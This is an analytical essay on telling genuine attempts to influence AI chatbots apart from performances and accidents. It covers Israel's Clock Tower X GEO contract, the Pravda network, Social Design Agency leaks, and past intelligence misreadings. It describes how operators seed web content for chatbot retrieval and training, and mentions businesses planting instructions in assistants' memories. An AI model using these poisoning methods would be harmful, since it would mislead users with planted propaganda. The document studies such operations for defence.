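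In a June 2026 filing, Clock Tower X (2026) listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million each, from April to October, all described as "Digital Advertising". The filing gives the purpose as a campaign against antisemitism and doesn't mention GPT. The payments total $31.5 million, about two-thirds of the $46.5 million that Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk* (2026) gives for the contract to influence chatbots. Much of that money may have been spent on ordinary advertising to people. Filings can also omit evidence of intent, and someone who read only this one wouldn't learn that the client had ever wanted to influence AI.

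The phrase "GPT framing results" is almost as vague as "train". Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* interpreted it as a plan to shape the data that models learn from. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built an imitation AI platform and tested whether it picked up content from nine new websites. The team found that well-sourced, factual and tightly organised text did best. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, described a more modest aim than the one Ynet inferred. He said the work was meant to make pages more likely to be retrieved, and that it was a misconception that one could persuade AI systems directly.

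Testing against an imitation chatbot would be hard to explain without a real interest in AI outputs. But the evidence is weaker than a private log would be, because the team described the testing to a journalist and had a service to sell. The team also claimed success but wouldn't publish any data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language taken from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network either. By July, Drop Site News had gotten Perplexity to cite one of Parscale's sites, Allyvia.org, as its top source for a question about military cooperation with Israel. Microsoft's Copilot cited the sites too. The apparent effect varied with the question, the chatbot and the month, although the intention stayed the same.

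The sites are only partly covert. Each presents itself as a separate organisation, but a page from Allyvia.org that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in February has a notice stating that the company distributes it "on behalf of the State of Israel". A chatbot can pass on the article's message to a user without the notice. The campaign's aim is clear, but it is debatable whether this makes it deceptive enough to count as an influence operation.

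Most of Parscale's sites have only a few hundred visitors a month, so a real attempt to influence AI can have very few human readers. The company wrote hundreds of articles for this purpose, published them on about a dozen sites, and tested the format, whereas the Pravda network's operators copied millions of articles and left machine-translation errors in them. One case can't establish what AI targeting normally looks like, and a less competent operator might well choose volume. But this case does show that an operation can target AI without publishing in high volume.

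### The trade in AI answers

Clock Tower X bought generative engine optimisation (GEO), a service that ordinary companies also buy. The optimiser first finds out which sources chatbots rely on for the questions a client cares about. Gadi Evron, a security entrepreneur quoted by Ynet, says "GEO maps which sources influence AI responses". The optimiser can then write pages with the qualities those sources have, or try to get the client mentioned on them, and check the chatbots' answers again. The businesses that Microsoft caught planting instructions in AI assistants' memories were pursuing the same goal by a cruder method.

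Because this trade exists, a page written to appear in chatbot answers may be a real attempt to influence AI without being propaganda. A propagandist may also hire a marketing firm that does this for all its clients, in which case the intent to reach chatbots could be the firm's more than the customer's.

Investigators already have to judge such cases without a contract that states the aim. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which the American advertising firm Piro runs with Israeli money. The institute published more than 100 articles in under a month, and 404 Media says it "appears designed" to feed language models. The Clock Tower X contract is relevant evidence here because it shows that the government funding the institute had recently paid another supplier to influence AI. This inference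 is much more direct than the one from Dougan to TigerWeb, but Piro could still have sold Israel a think tank for human readers and used AI to write the essays to save money.

Payment for measured changes in chatbot answers would best distinguish real results from show, but even the openly declared case lacks it. The Washington Examiner reports that Israel's contract with Clock Tower X measures success by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches. Parscale could in principle satisfy that clause through TikTok without changing any of ChatGPT's answers.

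## Evidence that operators exaggerate or seek attention

A contractor that reports on its own success has a reason to exaggerate it to its funder, while an operator that wants to frighten a foreign public has a reason to let people find out what it is doing. The two behaviors leave different traces. The best evidence of exaggeration to a funder comes from an earlier leak of Social Design Agency (SDA) files, in 2024.

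### What the agency told the Kremlin

Most of the 2024 files concern Doppelgänger, a campaign that began in 2022. The SDA and another contractor, Struktura, cloned the websites of newspapers such as Bild and The Washington Post under similar-looking addresses. Each clone carried one planted story, and its other links led to the real newspaper. Staff then posted comments on social media to draw readers to the clones.

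In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the agency's files to Süddeutsche Zeitung and Delfi Estonia. Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025), in *Influence by Design*, judged them authentic with high confidence, because most had intact metadata and some were still publicly accessible on a Russian cloud storage service. Some of the files also overlap with exhibits in an FBI affidavit that the US Justice Department released that September. This overlap may not be independent confirmation, since Thomas Rid, who studied the files for his essay "The Lies Russia Tells Itself" (2024), speculates that an American intelligence agency could have leaked them.

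Rid concluded that the agency's most important audience was its client, the Kremlin. In *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024), a podcast about the essay, he describes internal reports full of translated press clippings, some with the newspapers' logos redrawn in Russian. One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. In some documents, the agency boasted about Western exposure before giving any figures for what it had done. The first sentence of a promotional video for the presidential administration mentioned the name "Doppelgänger", which the campaign had acquired through its exposure.

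The agency used fact-checkers in a similar way. Bouchaud and colleagues describe an internal document that starts from Meta's count of misleading Facebook posts in the first half of 2023, which was 7.4 million for France and 6.8 million for Germany. To estimate its share, the agency picked one fact-checking organisation in each of four countries and calculated what percentage of that organisation's posts concerned SDA material. The agency concluded that the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany, and recommended expanding it to Italy and Spain.

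This method would exaggerate the output of almost any notorious campaign, because fact-checkers choose claims that seem important, and newspaper coverage makes a Kremlin operation seem important. If a tenth of a French fact-checker's posts had concerned the agency, the method would attribute 740,000 Facebook posts to it, however few it had written.

Outsiders have repeated some of the agency's figures as fact. Both Linna (2025) and CEPA's *We're Winning, Say Russia's Fake News Manufacturers* state that the SDA produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. But Rid puts its staff at slightly more than 100. To write that many comments, 100 people working eight hours a day without a day off would each have had to post one about every ten seconds. The comment logs that Rid examined have the mistakes and irregular timing of people working by hand. So either bots or outside suppliers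 posted most of the comments, or the figure is badly inflated. Rid did not accept the agency's claims of credit as proof that it had done anything.

### Two readings of the leak

Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, also worked from more than 3,000 leaked documents. They found that some Western analyses had overestimated Doppelgänger's impact, and that countermeasures had not worked as intended because the agency exploited them to strengthen its own position. LiberoReporter (2025), an Italian outlet that summarised their work, gives two examples: the agency filled the gap left by sanctions on Russian state media, and it obtained more money after the uproar over Doppelgänger's discovery.

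Rid agrees that exposure helped the agency, but he emphasises that it was a company selling shallow work to a client, and thinks it would presumably have been quite ineffective without the coverage. Pamment and Tsurtsumia place the agency in a long-term information war backed by the Russian state. They also treat attention as a goal of the campaigns, writing that "Being discovered is success" (quoted by the blogger onepercentrule in *Weapons of mass confusion*). A politician who denounces a forged article, for example, is still talking about the subject the forger chose.

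Rid reads the list of 163 press reports as sales material, but Pamment and Tsurtsumia think it also measures whether the campaign had entered public debate, which a sincere propagandist would want to know. Press clippings are therefore only moderate evidence that a campaign aimed at people is a performance, since the campaign's effect on opinion is very hard to measure directly. They would be stronger evidence in a campaign aimed at AI. Anyone can ask a chatbot a question and read the answer, so a contractor who reports only press coverage is ignoring an easy and much better measure.

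Chatbots hardly feature in the 2024 files. Rid found a single example involving AI, a June 2023 memo telling staff to use it for memes in the style of Monet and Gauguin. The agency's plans to influence chatbots, at least those with known dates, were written after the Western press had reported in early 2025 that Russia was corrupting AI. These dated plans include the ones Baker and Bengani found under the heading Project 2026. The timing fits a contractor that sells whatever the West fears, but it fits equally well with one that had just read about a promising new method.

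### The work behind the boasts

Although the agency exaggerated, some of its work did reach Facebook users. Bouchaud and colleagues searched 6,220 Doppelgänger advertisements on Facebook for 452 cartoons from the leak. They found 76 of the cartoons in 360 advertisements, and about two-thirds of those had appeared within a week of their creation. After the EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023, its advertisements on Facebook still drew an estimated 123,000 clicks and earned Meta at least $338,000, or about $2.75 a click.

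Notes from a June 2024 meeting of the agency's staff record that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, but that there were "loopholes" in France, Poland and Italy. The staff discussed using pictures without links and how much politics they could put in the text. Around the same time, researchers saw advertisements that used lookalike characters in place of ordinary letters, which makes key phrases harder for Meta's software to detect.

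This is difficult to reconcile with onepercentrule's claim that Doppelgänger's goal was "less to deceive and more to be discovered". Even an operator that only wanted to be discovered would have to get some advertisements past Meta for anyone to find them, but the cost and persistence suggest that the agency also wanted people to see its material.

A contractor paid for meeting targets has to produce whatever the customer counts. If the customer counts comments, the contractor will post comments, and some people will read them. A contractor judged on the number of articles will fill websites with text that crawlers can collect, even if nobody there cares about chatbots. The same contractor may work seriously on the part of a project that the customer checks and do the rest only for appearances. An investigator may therefore reach different conclusions about the SDA's sincerity for Facebook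 advertisements and for chatbots.

### Campaigns that profit from being noticed

Facebook introduced the term "perception hacking" for attempts to exploit the fear of foreign influence. As Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* explains, the operators try to convince people that such activity is going on. The USC Election Cybersecurity Initiative (2021) describes the intended result, which is that people stop trusting their institutions. (Saddam Hussein's ambiguity about his weapons was also meant to work on other people's fears.)

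Facebook's best-known example comes from the 2018 US midterm elections. The day before the vote, Facebook blocked more than 100 accounts after a tip from law enforcement. A website then appeared that claimed to belong to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" that had targeted American voters since 2014. The site listed Instagram accounts as the agency's work. According to a 2021 Facebook threat report, the operators claimed to run thousands of fake accounts and to be able to sway the result.

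The operators risked very little by making the boast, because Facebook had already shut down most of the accounts on the list, according to the Indian newspaper Udayavani. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, warned that trolls have an incentive to exaggerate their influence.

But there had been a real operation. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* examined what was left of the 99 Instagram accounts, 36 Facebook accounts and six Facebook pages that Facebook removed. About 1.25 million people had followed at least one of them, and a fan account for the comedian John Oliver had more than 95,000 followers. Many posts were harmless pictures of celebrities, apparently meant to build an audience before the operators began posting about politics. An operator who only wanted to bluff is unlikely to have spent months doing this. DFRLab was cautious about the website's claim, and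 in November 2018 Facebook did not attribute the accounts to the agency. However, the list included some accounts that Facebook had not yet blocked, so whoever published it probably had inside knowledge of the operation. Most likely, the operators made a real attempt, lost most of their accounts, and used what remained for a bluff.

An operator could exaggerate its influence on chatbots too. Once developers have blocked its websites, it loses nothing by announcing that it has already corrupted the models. The claim would also be hard to disprove, because nobody can easily trace what a particular page contributed to a model's training.

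Operation Overload seeks attention more directly. CheckFirst and the research group Reset Tech named it in June 2024, after finding that its operators had flooded more than 800 newsrooms, fact-checkers and other organisations with emails and posts asking them to verify fake stories that the operators had made themselves. Answering the requests uses up fact-checkers' time, and every published correction shows the fake to people who would otherwise have missed it. The operation, also known as Matryoshka, has since targeted the 2025 German election, the 2026 Swedish election and the French presidential election due in 2027, according to Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X*.

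Nobody has yet identified the people behind Overload. They seek attention for their fakes and may sincerely want people to see them. The 2018 website was meant to draw attention to its operators' supposed power, and only that kind of attention-seeking is clearly a performance.

Overload's operators send requests to fact-checkers, which suggests that they weren't thinking about chatbots. Every published correction helps to fill a data void, so an operator trying to exploit data voids should avoid fact-checkers.

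### Signs of a performance

The most useful sign is probably what an operator measures. Someone trying to change chatbots' answers should be collecting those answers, while someone who only wants to look effective needs only press coverage. But a sincere, incompetent operator might also collect only press coverage, having believed a newspaper report that the chatbots are corrupted. Coverage of NewsGuard's audit is harder to interpret because the audit measured how often chatbots repeated the Pravda network's stories, so a clipping about it also contains data on chatbots' answers. Investigators would then need to find out whether the staff studied which stories the chatbots repeated and wrote more like them, or just forwarded the 33% figure to the customer.

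Whether an operator hides its work is better evidence of who the audience is than of whether the operator is sincere. A performance for a foreign public fails if that public never hears of it, but one for a paymaster can stay secret from everyone else. Graphika's *Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered* discusses Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that ran for at least six years using forged documents and accounts that it mostly used once. The operators put secrecy ahead of engagement, and many of their stories went unnoticed, so the operation is very unlikely to have been a show for the foreign public. But they could have been filling a quota, since they kept writing for years without readers and apparently without much pressure to find any. Graphika could not establish their motive.

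Incompetence can also be mistaken for self-promotion. Rid describes the SDA as a very soft target with unprofessional security, so the repeated exposure of its plans doesn't mean it wants them public. A speech to possible clients, like John Mark Dougan's in Moscow, is much better evidence of self-promotion than a hacked file.

An operator that is really trying to influence AI models will probably also fix faults that keep its content out of them. The Glassbridge sites had a fault that kept Common Crawl from saving their article text. An operator that only wanted to impress a customer could ignore it, because the customer would still see the article in a browser. A sincere operator might also miss it because it never thought to check the archive. The way the same people handle other obstacles can help distinguish the two. The SDA noticed that Facebook was rejecting its advertisements and looked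 for ways round the problem. If it ignored an equally obvious problem with chatbots for a year, incompetence would be a less convincing explanation than it would be for an unknown web developer. An operator may also leave a fault alone to save money. *Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026) cites research suggesting that many Doppelgänger clones were basic because their creators expected to lose them.

After exposure, an operator seriously trying to influence chatbots should expect developers to block its domains, and would do well to move quietly to new ones with no visible connection to the old. An operator seeking attention would keep the name that journalists recognise. An incompetent one might carry on as before, either unaware of the block or encouraged by the headlines. Doppelgänger and the Chinese operation Spamouflage both continued at scale after major takedowns, as Colley notes, while Secondary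 Infektion's output fell sharply. The Pravda operators expanded after VIGINUM exposed them, and later moved dozens of sites to a single domain that a developer can easily block. The move is only weak evidence that they were indifferent to chatbots, because the accusation that they were targeting AI became widespread some months later.

Incompetence could also explain each of these signs, which makes them weaker evidence. Suppose 90% of performers never check what chatbots answer, while among sincere operators, 10% of the competent ones and 70% of the incompetent ones never check. If every sincere operator were competent, complete internal records showing no checks would favour the performative explanation by 9 to 1. If half were incompetent, 40% of sincere operators would never check, and the ratio would fall to 2.25 to 1.

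### Publicity as a reward

Any report that an operation has corrupted chatbots is useful to a contractor, who can show it to the customer, as the SDA did with coverage of Doppelgänger. Such a report may also attract competitors. Rid describes a feedback loop in which fear of influence operations brings more states and contractors into the business, which increases the threat.

Western organisations can also profit from alarm. Reporters who cover disinformation full time need stories, and charities need to impress their funders. Rid jokes that people in Moscow, Brussels and Washington can make money by exaggerating the effect of disinformation, perhaps most of all in Washington. Companies that sell chatbot audits have a similar incentive.

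Rid nevertheless thinks that researchers should expose these operations, because saying too little also helps the operators. Developers can't block a domain they have never heard of. Graphika argues for detailed exposure because exposure may have caused the drop in Secondary Infektion's output. By April 2020 several research teams knew the operation's habits well enough to spot its new stories. Colley favours naming and punishing the people responsible to make operations less worthwhile for them, but acknowledges that there is little evidence that this deters them for long.

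Pamment and Tsurtsumia found that the SDA turned countermeasures to its advantage, which was possible because it could sell its notoriety. Graphika's experience with Secondary Infektion was different because that operation needed secrecy, which exposure destroyed. A publisher who doesn't know which kind of operator it is dealing with can still publish lists of domains, servers and copied text, which hinder both kinds, and leave out dramatic estimates of the operation's power, which mainly help operators that sell their notoriety.

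Rid also recommends matching the size of the audience to the seriousness of the operation, so that some findings go only to specialists and platforms. For chatbots, researchers could send the operation's domains to developers first and keep any public account modest. An operator promoting its work to clients would find "Four of 416 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim" much less useful than "Moscow has infected Western AI".

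Even embarrassing publicity may not end a contract. Rid thought the 2024 leak had probably embarrassed the SDA in front of its funders. The files Baker and Bengani reviewed run to April 2026, so the agency evidently stayed in business.

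## How analysts have misread intent before

Analysts confused performances, accidents and real attempts with one another long before chatbots existed. In four of the five cases below, people saw a hostile plan that didn't exist or that belonged to somebody else, and in the fifth, a company overlooked a real one.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They had some reason to think so, because Iraq had hidden weapons from UN inspectors in the early 1990s, obstructed inspections for years, and couldn't account for materials it had once owned. The Defense Department's *DoD Briefing on Iraqi Denial and Deception*, from the same month, credited the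 Iraqis with "a mastery" of hiding secrets and misleading inspectors.

After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles. In a 2006 study of its mistake, quoted in Time, the CIA gave a partial explanation. Inspections in the early 1990s had been more intrusive than Iraq's leaders expected, so they apparently panicked and secretly destroyed much of what they hadn't declared, along with the evidence. When inspectors later asked for proof that the weapons were gone, Iraq had little to show them.

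Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt about whether Iraq had banned weapons. FBI agents held 20 formal interviews and at least five casual conversations with him in 2004 (National Security Archive, 2009). One agent, George Piro, noted that Saddam believed Iraq "could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran". According to Reuters' *FBI says Saddam's weapons bluff aimed at Iran*, he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how Washington would react if he kept the inspectors out. On this account, he obstructed inspections partly to hide Iraq's weakness from Iran, and Washington mistook this for an effort to hide weapons.

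Saddam's performance was probably only part of the explanation. The account comes from what he said as a prisoner, and others have since simplified it. The National Security Archive (2013) summarises it as Saddam saying he lied about the weapons to keep Iran guessing. But the CIA study, quoted by PJ Media (2012), concluded that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995. Iraq truthfully denied having the weapons but made the denial hard to check. The interviews have weaknesses too. As the blog Emptywheel (2009) points out, when Piro asked about the threat from Iran, Saddam first talked about a security agreement with the United States. Piro said this was unlikely and suggested that Iraq would have needed to rebuild its weapons programme. Saddam answered that Iraq "would have done what was necessary", and the head of the American weapons search treated this as an admission.

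The analysts' main error was to neglect the possibility that Iraq had changed its behaviour. The CIA study says they didn't spend enough time on it. They also read signs of openness and signs of concealment the same way, so Iraq's clumsy but genuine attempts to be more open "seemed to confirm" that it was good at hiding things.

A simple check on the probabilities would have exposed this mistake. Suppose obstruction was 90% likely if Iraq had hidden weapons and 60% likely if it had none. Seeing obstruction would then multiply the odds of hidden weapons by 1.5. Cooperation would be 10% likely if Iraq had hidden weapons and 40% likely if it had none, so seeing cooperation should multiply the odds by 0.25. An analyst can't count both as signs of guilt. Nor can an analyst count both high and low rates of repeated falsehoods in chatbot audits as signs of guilt.

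### A burnt-out pump in Illinois

In November 2011 a water pump failed at a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman found in the control system's logs that someone had logged in from a Russian internet address in June. Two days after the utility began investigating the failure, a state intelligence centre released a report, "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion", that blamed the login. The press soon described the failure as the first time a hacker had destroyed American infrastructure.

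The login was by Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. Zetter (2011) found, in *Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*, that he had been on holiday in Russia with his family when the utility rang his mobile phone and asked him to look at some data. Investigators saw his username next to the Russian address in the log and assumed that a hacker had stolen his password (Zetter, 2011; Associated Press, 2011), but nobody rang him to check.

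The intelligence centre's report also linked the supposed intrusion to unrelated "glitches" that staff had noticed in the remote access system for two or three months before the pump failed. Mimlitz thought the glitches came from network changes that another contractor had made a year earlier. The report claimed that someone had switched the control system on and off, but there was no sign of this, and the logs showed that the pump had failed for an electrical or mechanical reason.

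One phone call would have prevented this mistake. The analysts could also have asked how well a login in June explains a broken pump in November. A saboteur would have had to get in, do nothing for five months and then destroy a single pump, whereas old pumps often burn out.

In a similar case at the end of 2016, US officials apparently told The Washington Post about a suspected Russian intrusion at a Vermont utility before investigators had worked out what had happened. According to Fortune (2017), investigators found malware on an employee's laptop, but it was Neutrino, a common program that usually spreads through online advertising, and it probably had nothing to do with the Russian campaign.

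For a suspicious website, the equivalent of phoning Mimlitz is checking whether the publishing software produces the suspicious setting by default. It often does, as the earlier discussion of sitemaps and snippet settings showed.

### Hamilton 68 and the accounts nobody checked

Hamilton 68 was a public dashboard that followed more than 600 Twitter accounts "linked, wittingly or unwittingly" to Russian influence activities. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group in Washington, ran it from August 2017 to December 2018. It displayed the hashtags and links these accounts shared each day. Journalists and politicians often reported the results as the work of Russian bots.

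In January 2018, the hashtag #releasethememo spread among Americans who wanted Congress to publish a memo criticising the FBI. Several prominent Democrats blamed Russian accounts. The Twitter Files, a series of internal company messages that the journalist Matt Taibbi later published, traces their statements and the press coverage to the Hamilton dashboard. Twitter's staff had noticed this at the time. "All the swirl is based on Hamilton," wrote Yoel Roth of the trust and safety team. When the staff reviewed the accounts, they found them "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots", according to another part of the series.

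The dashboard's makers have a reasonable defence. They wrote from the beginning that the network was complex, and later added that some of the accounts belonged to real users and many weren't in Russia. They say they corrected journalists, including conservative ones, who misused the data. They concluded at the time that Russian-linked accounts were probably "a very, very small percentage" of the #releasethememo activity. Data Twitter released about a year later contained over 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts it had tied to foreign operations, so there was some foreign involvement.

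But the design made the misreading easy. The makers used an algorithm to select accounts that engaged with Russian media and influence operations, and did not review each one. In their defence, they point out that the accounts mostly discussed Russia, Ukraine and Syria and often linked to RT. Accounts selected for engaging with Russian media would do that whether or not anyone in Moscow was directing them. The makers also kept the list secret to protect the users' privacy, so outsiders couldn't check it for mistakes.

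Reviewing a small random sample of the accounts would have helped. If a fifth of them belonged to ordinary people, a sample of 20 would have had a 99% chance of including at least one. The dashboard also didn't measure how much of a hashtag's total traffic came from the accounts it tracked, which its users needed to know.

Taibbi then misread intent himself when he called the dashboard "one of the great media frauds of all time" in Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*. A fraud requires someone who means to deceive, and the published warnings are evidence against that. Careless selection and reading explain most of what happened.

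### False clues in the Olympic malware

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted the Games' Wi-Fi and website. Researchers at Cisco named it Olympic Destroyer. Within days, security companies had found code resembling that of several known groups, some of them Chinese. The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group.

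The clue was the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to the files they produce. It lists the versions of the tools that built the program. The header in one of the Olympic Destroyer files exactly matched one in Lazarus malware, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But Igor Soumenkov and his colleagues at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the header listed tools from the 1990s, while the code in the file needed a much newer version. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus malware.

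In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this attack and several others. Prosecutors said the officers had imitated Lazarus on purpose. They also suggested that the motive was the ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag at these Games, which was imposed because of a state doping scheme.

Analysts who accepted the clue pointing to North Korea would have got both the culprit and the motive wrong. They would have had to explain why North Korea wanted to wreck an event in Pyeongchang to which it had sent athletes and a senior delegation, and that difficulty was a reason to re-examine the clue.

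Kaspersky checked an impressive clue against dull details that a forger would probably not have thought about. The check illustrates Pope and colleagues' argument that analysts shouldn't throw away weak evidence. It also suggests caution about anything that looks like proof of AI targeting, such as a robots.txt rule that allows AI crawlers by name, because an operator who wants to alarm people could add one in a minute. Investigators could check the same site for signs that somebody had made the pages easier for those crawlers to read, which would take more work to fake.

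### The advertisements that Facebook missed

Two days after the 2016 US presidential election, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on the site had influenced the result. He said such stories were a very small part of what people saw there.

Ten months later, on 6 September 2017, Facebook disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and pages, probably run from Russia, had spent roughly $100,000 on about 3,000 advertisements between June 2015 and May 2017. Most of the ads were about divisive subjects such as race, immigration and guns, and didn't mention the election or a candidate. The accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll factory. Later that month, Zuckerberg wrote that he regretted calling the idea crazy.

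The advertisements are evidence of intent, but his original remark was about effect, and he may have been largely right. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the agency's posts on Twitter and found no meaningful link between seeing them and changes in people's attitudes or votes. The mistake was letting a belief about effect discourage a search for an operation. The advertisements cost about $33 each on average, so nobody would have noticed them in site-wide figures.

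Much of the fake news also had an ordinary explanation. Many of the stories came from people who wanted advertising revenue, including young people in the town of Veles in what is now North Macedonia. But an explanation can be true of most of the material and still be wrong about the part that matters. Even if most Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers gets there by accident, someone could still be placing some of it deliberately.

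Checking who the buyers were eventually worked, because Facebook had records of who had opened the accounts and paid for the advertisements. In one search, its staff looked for purchases with only weak signs of a connection to Russia, such as an American internet address on an account whose language was set to Russian. AI developers have no such records for the web pages they collect, because nobody pays them to crawl a site. But they could search their chatbot logs for accounts that repeatedly ask about the same obscure false stories, then compare the dates of those questions with changes to the pages the chatbot cites.

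### From "appears" to "almost certainly"

Caveats often disappear when other people repeat a judgement. The CIA published an unclassified version of its Iraq estimate a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004) found "striking differences" from the classified original. The Senate Intelligence Committee later criticised the public version for leaving out expressions of doubt.

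The claim about the Pravda network's purpose has also become firmer as different organisations have written about it. The American Sunlight Project wrote on 26 February 2025 that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models. It based this on the sites' poor usability, small readership, timing and search optimisation, and listed two other motives that could also be true.

Eight days later, NewsGuard reported that the network was "deliberately infiltrating" the data that chatbots retrieve, and wrote that it "has confirmed" this. It left out the other two motives. It added its chatbot audit, which measured effect, and John Mark Dougan's talk in Moscow, which is evidence about Dougan. Later in the report, NewsGuard used less certain wording, writing that the network "appears to be focused" on saturating search results and calling the operation an "apparent AI infiltration effort".

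NewsGuard took some of its supporting figures from the American Sunlight Project but reported them differently. The group had counted 955 visits to the US edition in December 2024, but NewsGuard gives 955 as the average number of monthly visitors to pravda-en.com, a different site. NewsGuard also presents the group's estimate of 3.6 million articles a year, extrapolated from two-day samples in January and February 2025, as a count for 2024. It dates the network's launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. That date contradicts the American Sunlight Project's argument based on timing, but NewsGuard still says its findings confirm the group's report.

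The two organisations also cited each other. The American Sunlight Project cited a June 2024 NewsGuard audit as evidence that Russian disinformation had already tainted language models, "intentionally or otherwise", and NewsGuard then noted the citation. The audit covered false stories from Dougan's fake local news sites, so it wasn't evidence about the purpose of the Pravda network.

Coverage differed in how confidently it attributed intent. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) kept the American Sunlight Project's hedge and wrote that the network "appeared aimed at influencing chatbots". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* said that, according to researchers, this was "the initiative's main goal". Meduza also described the problem as one of training data, although NewsGuard had only tested retrieval.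 The Alliance for Securing Democracy, which had run Hamilton 68, did the same in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Lawfare cited NewsGuard's audit as an example of "direct, deliberate attempts to corrupt these systems".

The reported scale of the effect also grew. The chatbots NewsGuard tested had cited 92 different Pravda articles, about one in 39,000 of the supposed 3.6 million, but NewsGuard wrote that all 3.6 million "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems. When DFRLab described the findings in March 2025, it said that AI tools had incorporated "millions of records" from the network.

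A year later, the claim appeared in *TildeOpen LLM*, in which Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a language model from the Latvian company Tilde. They write that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024 with the "apparent primary objective" of flooding training data, citing only the American Sunlight Project and NewsGuard. They used the claim to help justify extra filtering of Russian text. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by topic and deleted the clusters about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects, about 5% of the total. Their filter for sanctioned domains didn't depend on the network's purpose, because they considered filtering those domains a legal obligation.

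In April 2026 DFRLab wrote that the network was "almost certainly intended" to shape the responses of certain models. It cited earlier investigations by itself and CheckFirst, the American Sunlight Project and NewsGuard as showing that Russian propaganda could get into retrieval. It didn't mention the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, published six months earlier, which had found a much smaller effect.

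| Source | Wording on purpose | New evidence of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| American Sunlight Project, February 2025 | "appears to be set up" | Usability, readership, timing, search optimisation |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | "deliberately infiltrating" | A talk by a different operator |
| Meduza, March 2025 | "the initiative's main goal" | None |
| Bergmanis and colleagues, March 2026 | "apparent primary objective" | None |
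| DFRLab, April 2026 | "almost certainly intended" | Settings that admit crawlers, and a sitemap |

Some points support DFRLab's greater confidence. It had followed the network for more than a year and may know more than it has published. The sites had kept publishing at a huge rate without gaining many direct readers, and Common Crawl was collecting many more of their pages. By 2026 the operators had also had a year to read that their articles were turning up in chatbots. If they knew and carried on, they at least accepted that effect, but this doesn't show that they wanted it. An operator who didn't care about chatbots would have carried on too.

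If "appears" in February 2025 meant a probability of 60%, the odds were 1.5 to 1. The stronger wording, "almost certainly", usually means at least 95%, or 19 to 1, so new evidence would have to multiply the odds by almost 13 to justify it. Earlier sections gave likelihood ratios of about 1.1 for sites that admit AI crawlers, 1.25 for a noticeable effect in an audit and 1.2 for another operator's boast, the last two based on invented numbers. Together they multiply the odds by 1.65, which raises 60% to about 71%. Other analysts would choose different figures, but they would struggle to reach 13 with these items. The leaked Social Design Agency plans can't make up the difference, because reporters described them only after DFRLab's article had appeared.

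Sceptics have also misreported the evidence. Alena Radina, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2025), asks whether the worry about "AI grooming" is a moral panic. She tried a few questions on ChatGPT and Copilot, found no Pravda links, and rightly called the test anecdotal. But she writes that the Pravda network publishes around 155 stories a day. That is less than a hundredth of the rate in CheckFirst's archive for 2025, and may be the figure for a single edition.

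### Circular reporting

Intelligence analysts use the term "circular reporting" for cases where a piece of information seems to have several independent sources because the sources have been repeating each other. Nearly all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. His claims led to many separate reports, so they looked like a body of evidence. Coverage of Russian bots similarly included many stories that relied on a single source, the Hamilton 68 dashboard.

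With the Pravda network, the loop may include an operator. Radina notes that Australia's ABC quoted Dougan as saying his websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence". No known measurement could support this claim. But the number is close to the 32% and 33% in NewsGuard's audits, and the most likely explanation is that Dougan adapted one of those figures. A reader who saw both the audit and the ABC's report might think an investigator and a propagandist had independently reached about the same figure.

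The remedy is to trace each claim to its origin, as with any evidence that shares a source. In the Pravda case, the claims trace back to the American Sunlight Project's arguments about design and traffic, some chatbot answers, a speech and two files on a web server.

### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging means assuming that other people think as you would in their place. American analysts found it hard to believe that a leader without banned weapons would risk a war rather than prove he had none. They had "analytic liabilities" that kept them from seeing the issue "through an Iraqi prism", according to a CIA study described in *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012). A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) thought Washington had "no analogue" for Saddam Hussein's way of thinking, and that even intelligence analysts had few chances to talk to people inside Iraq.

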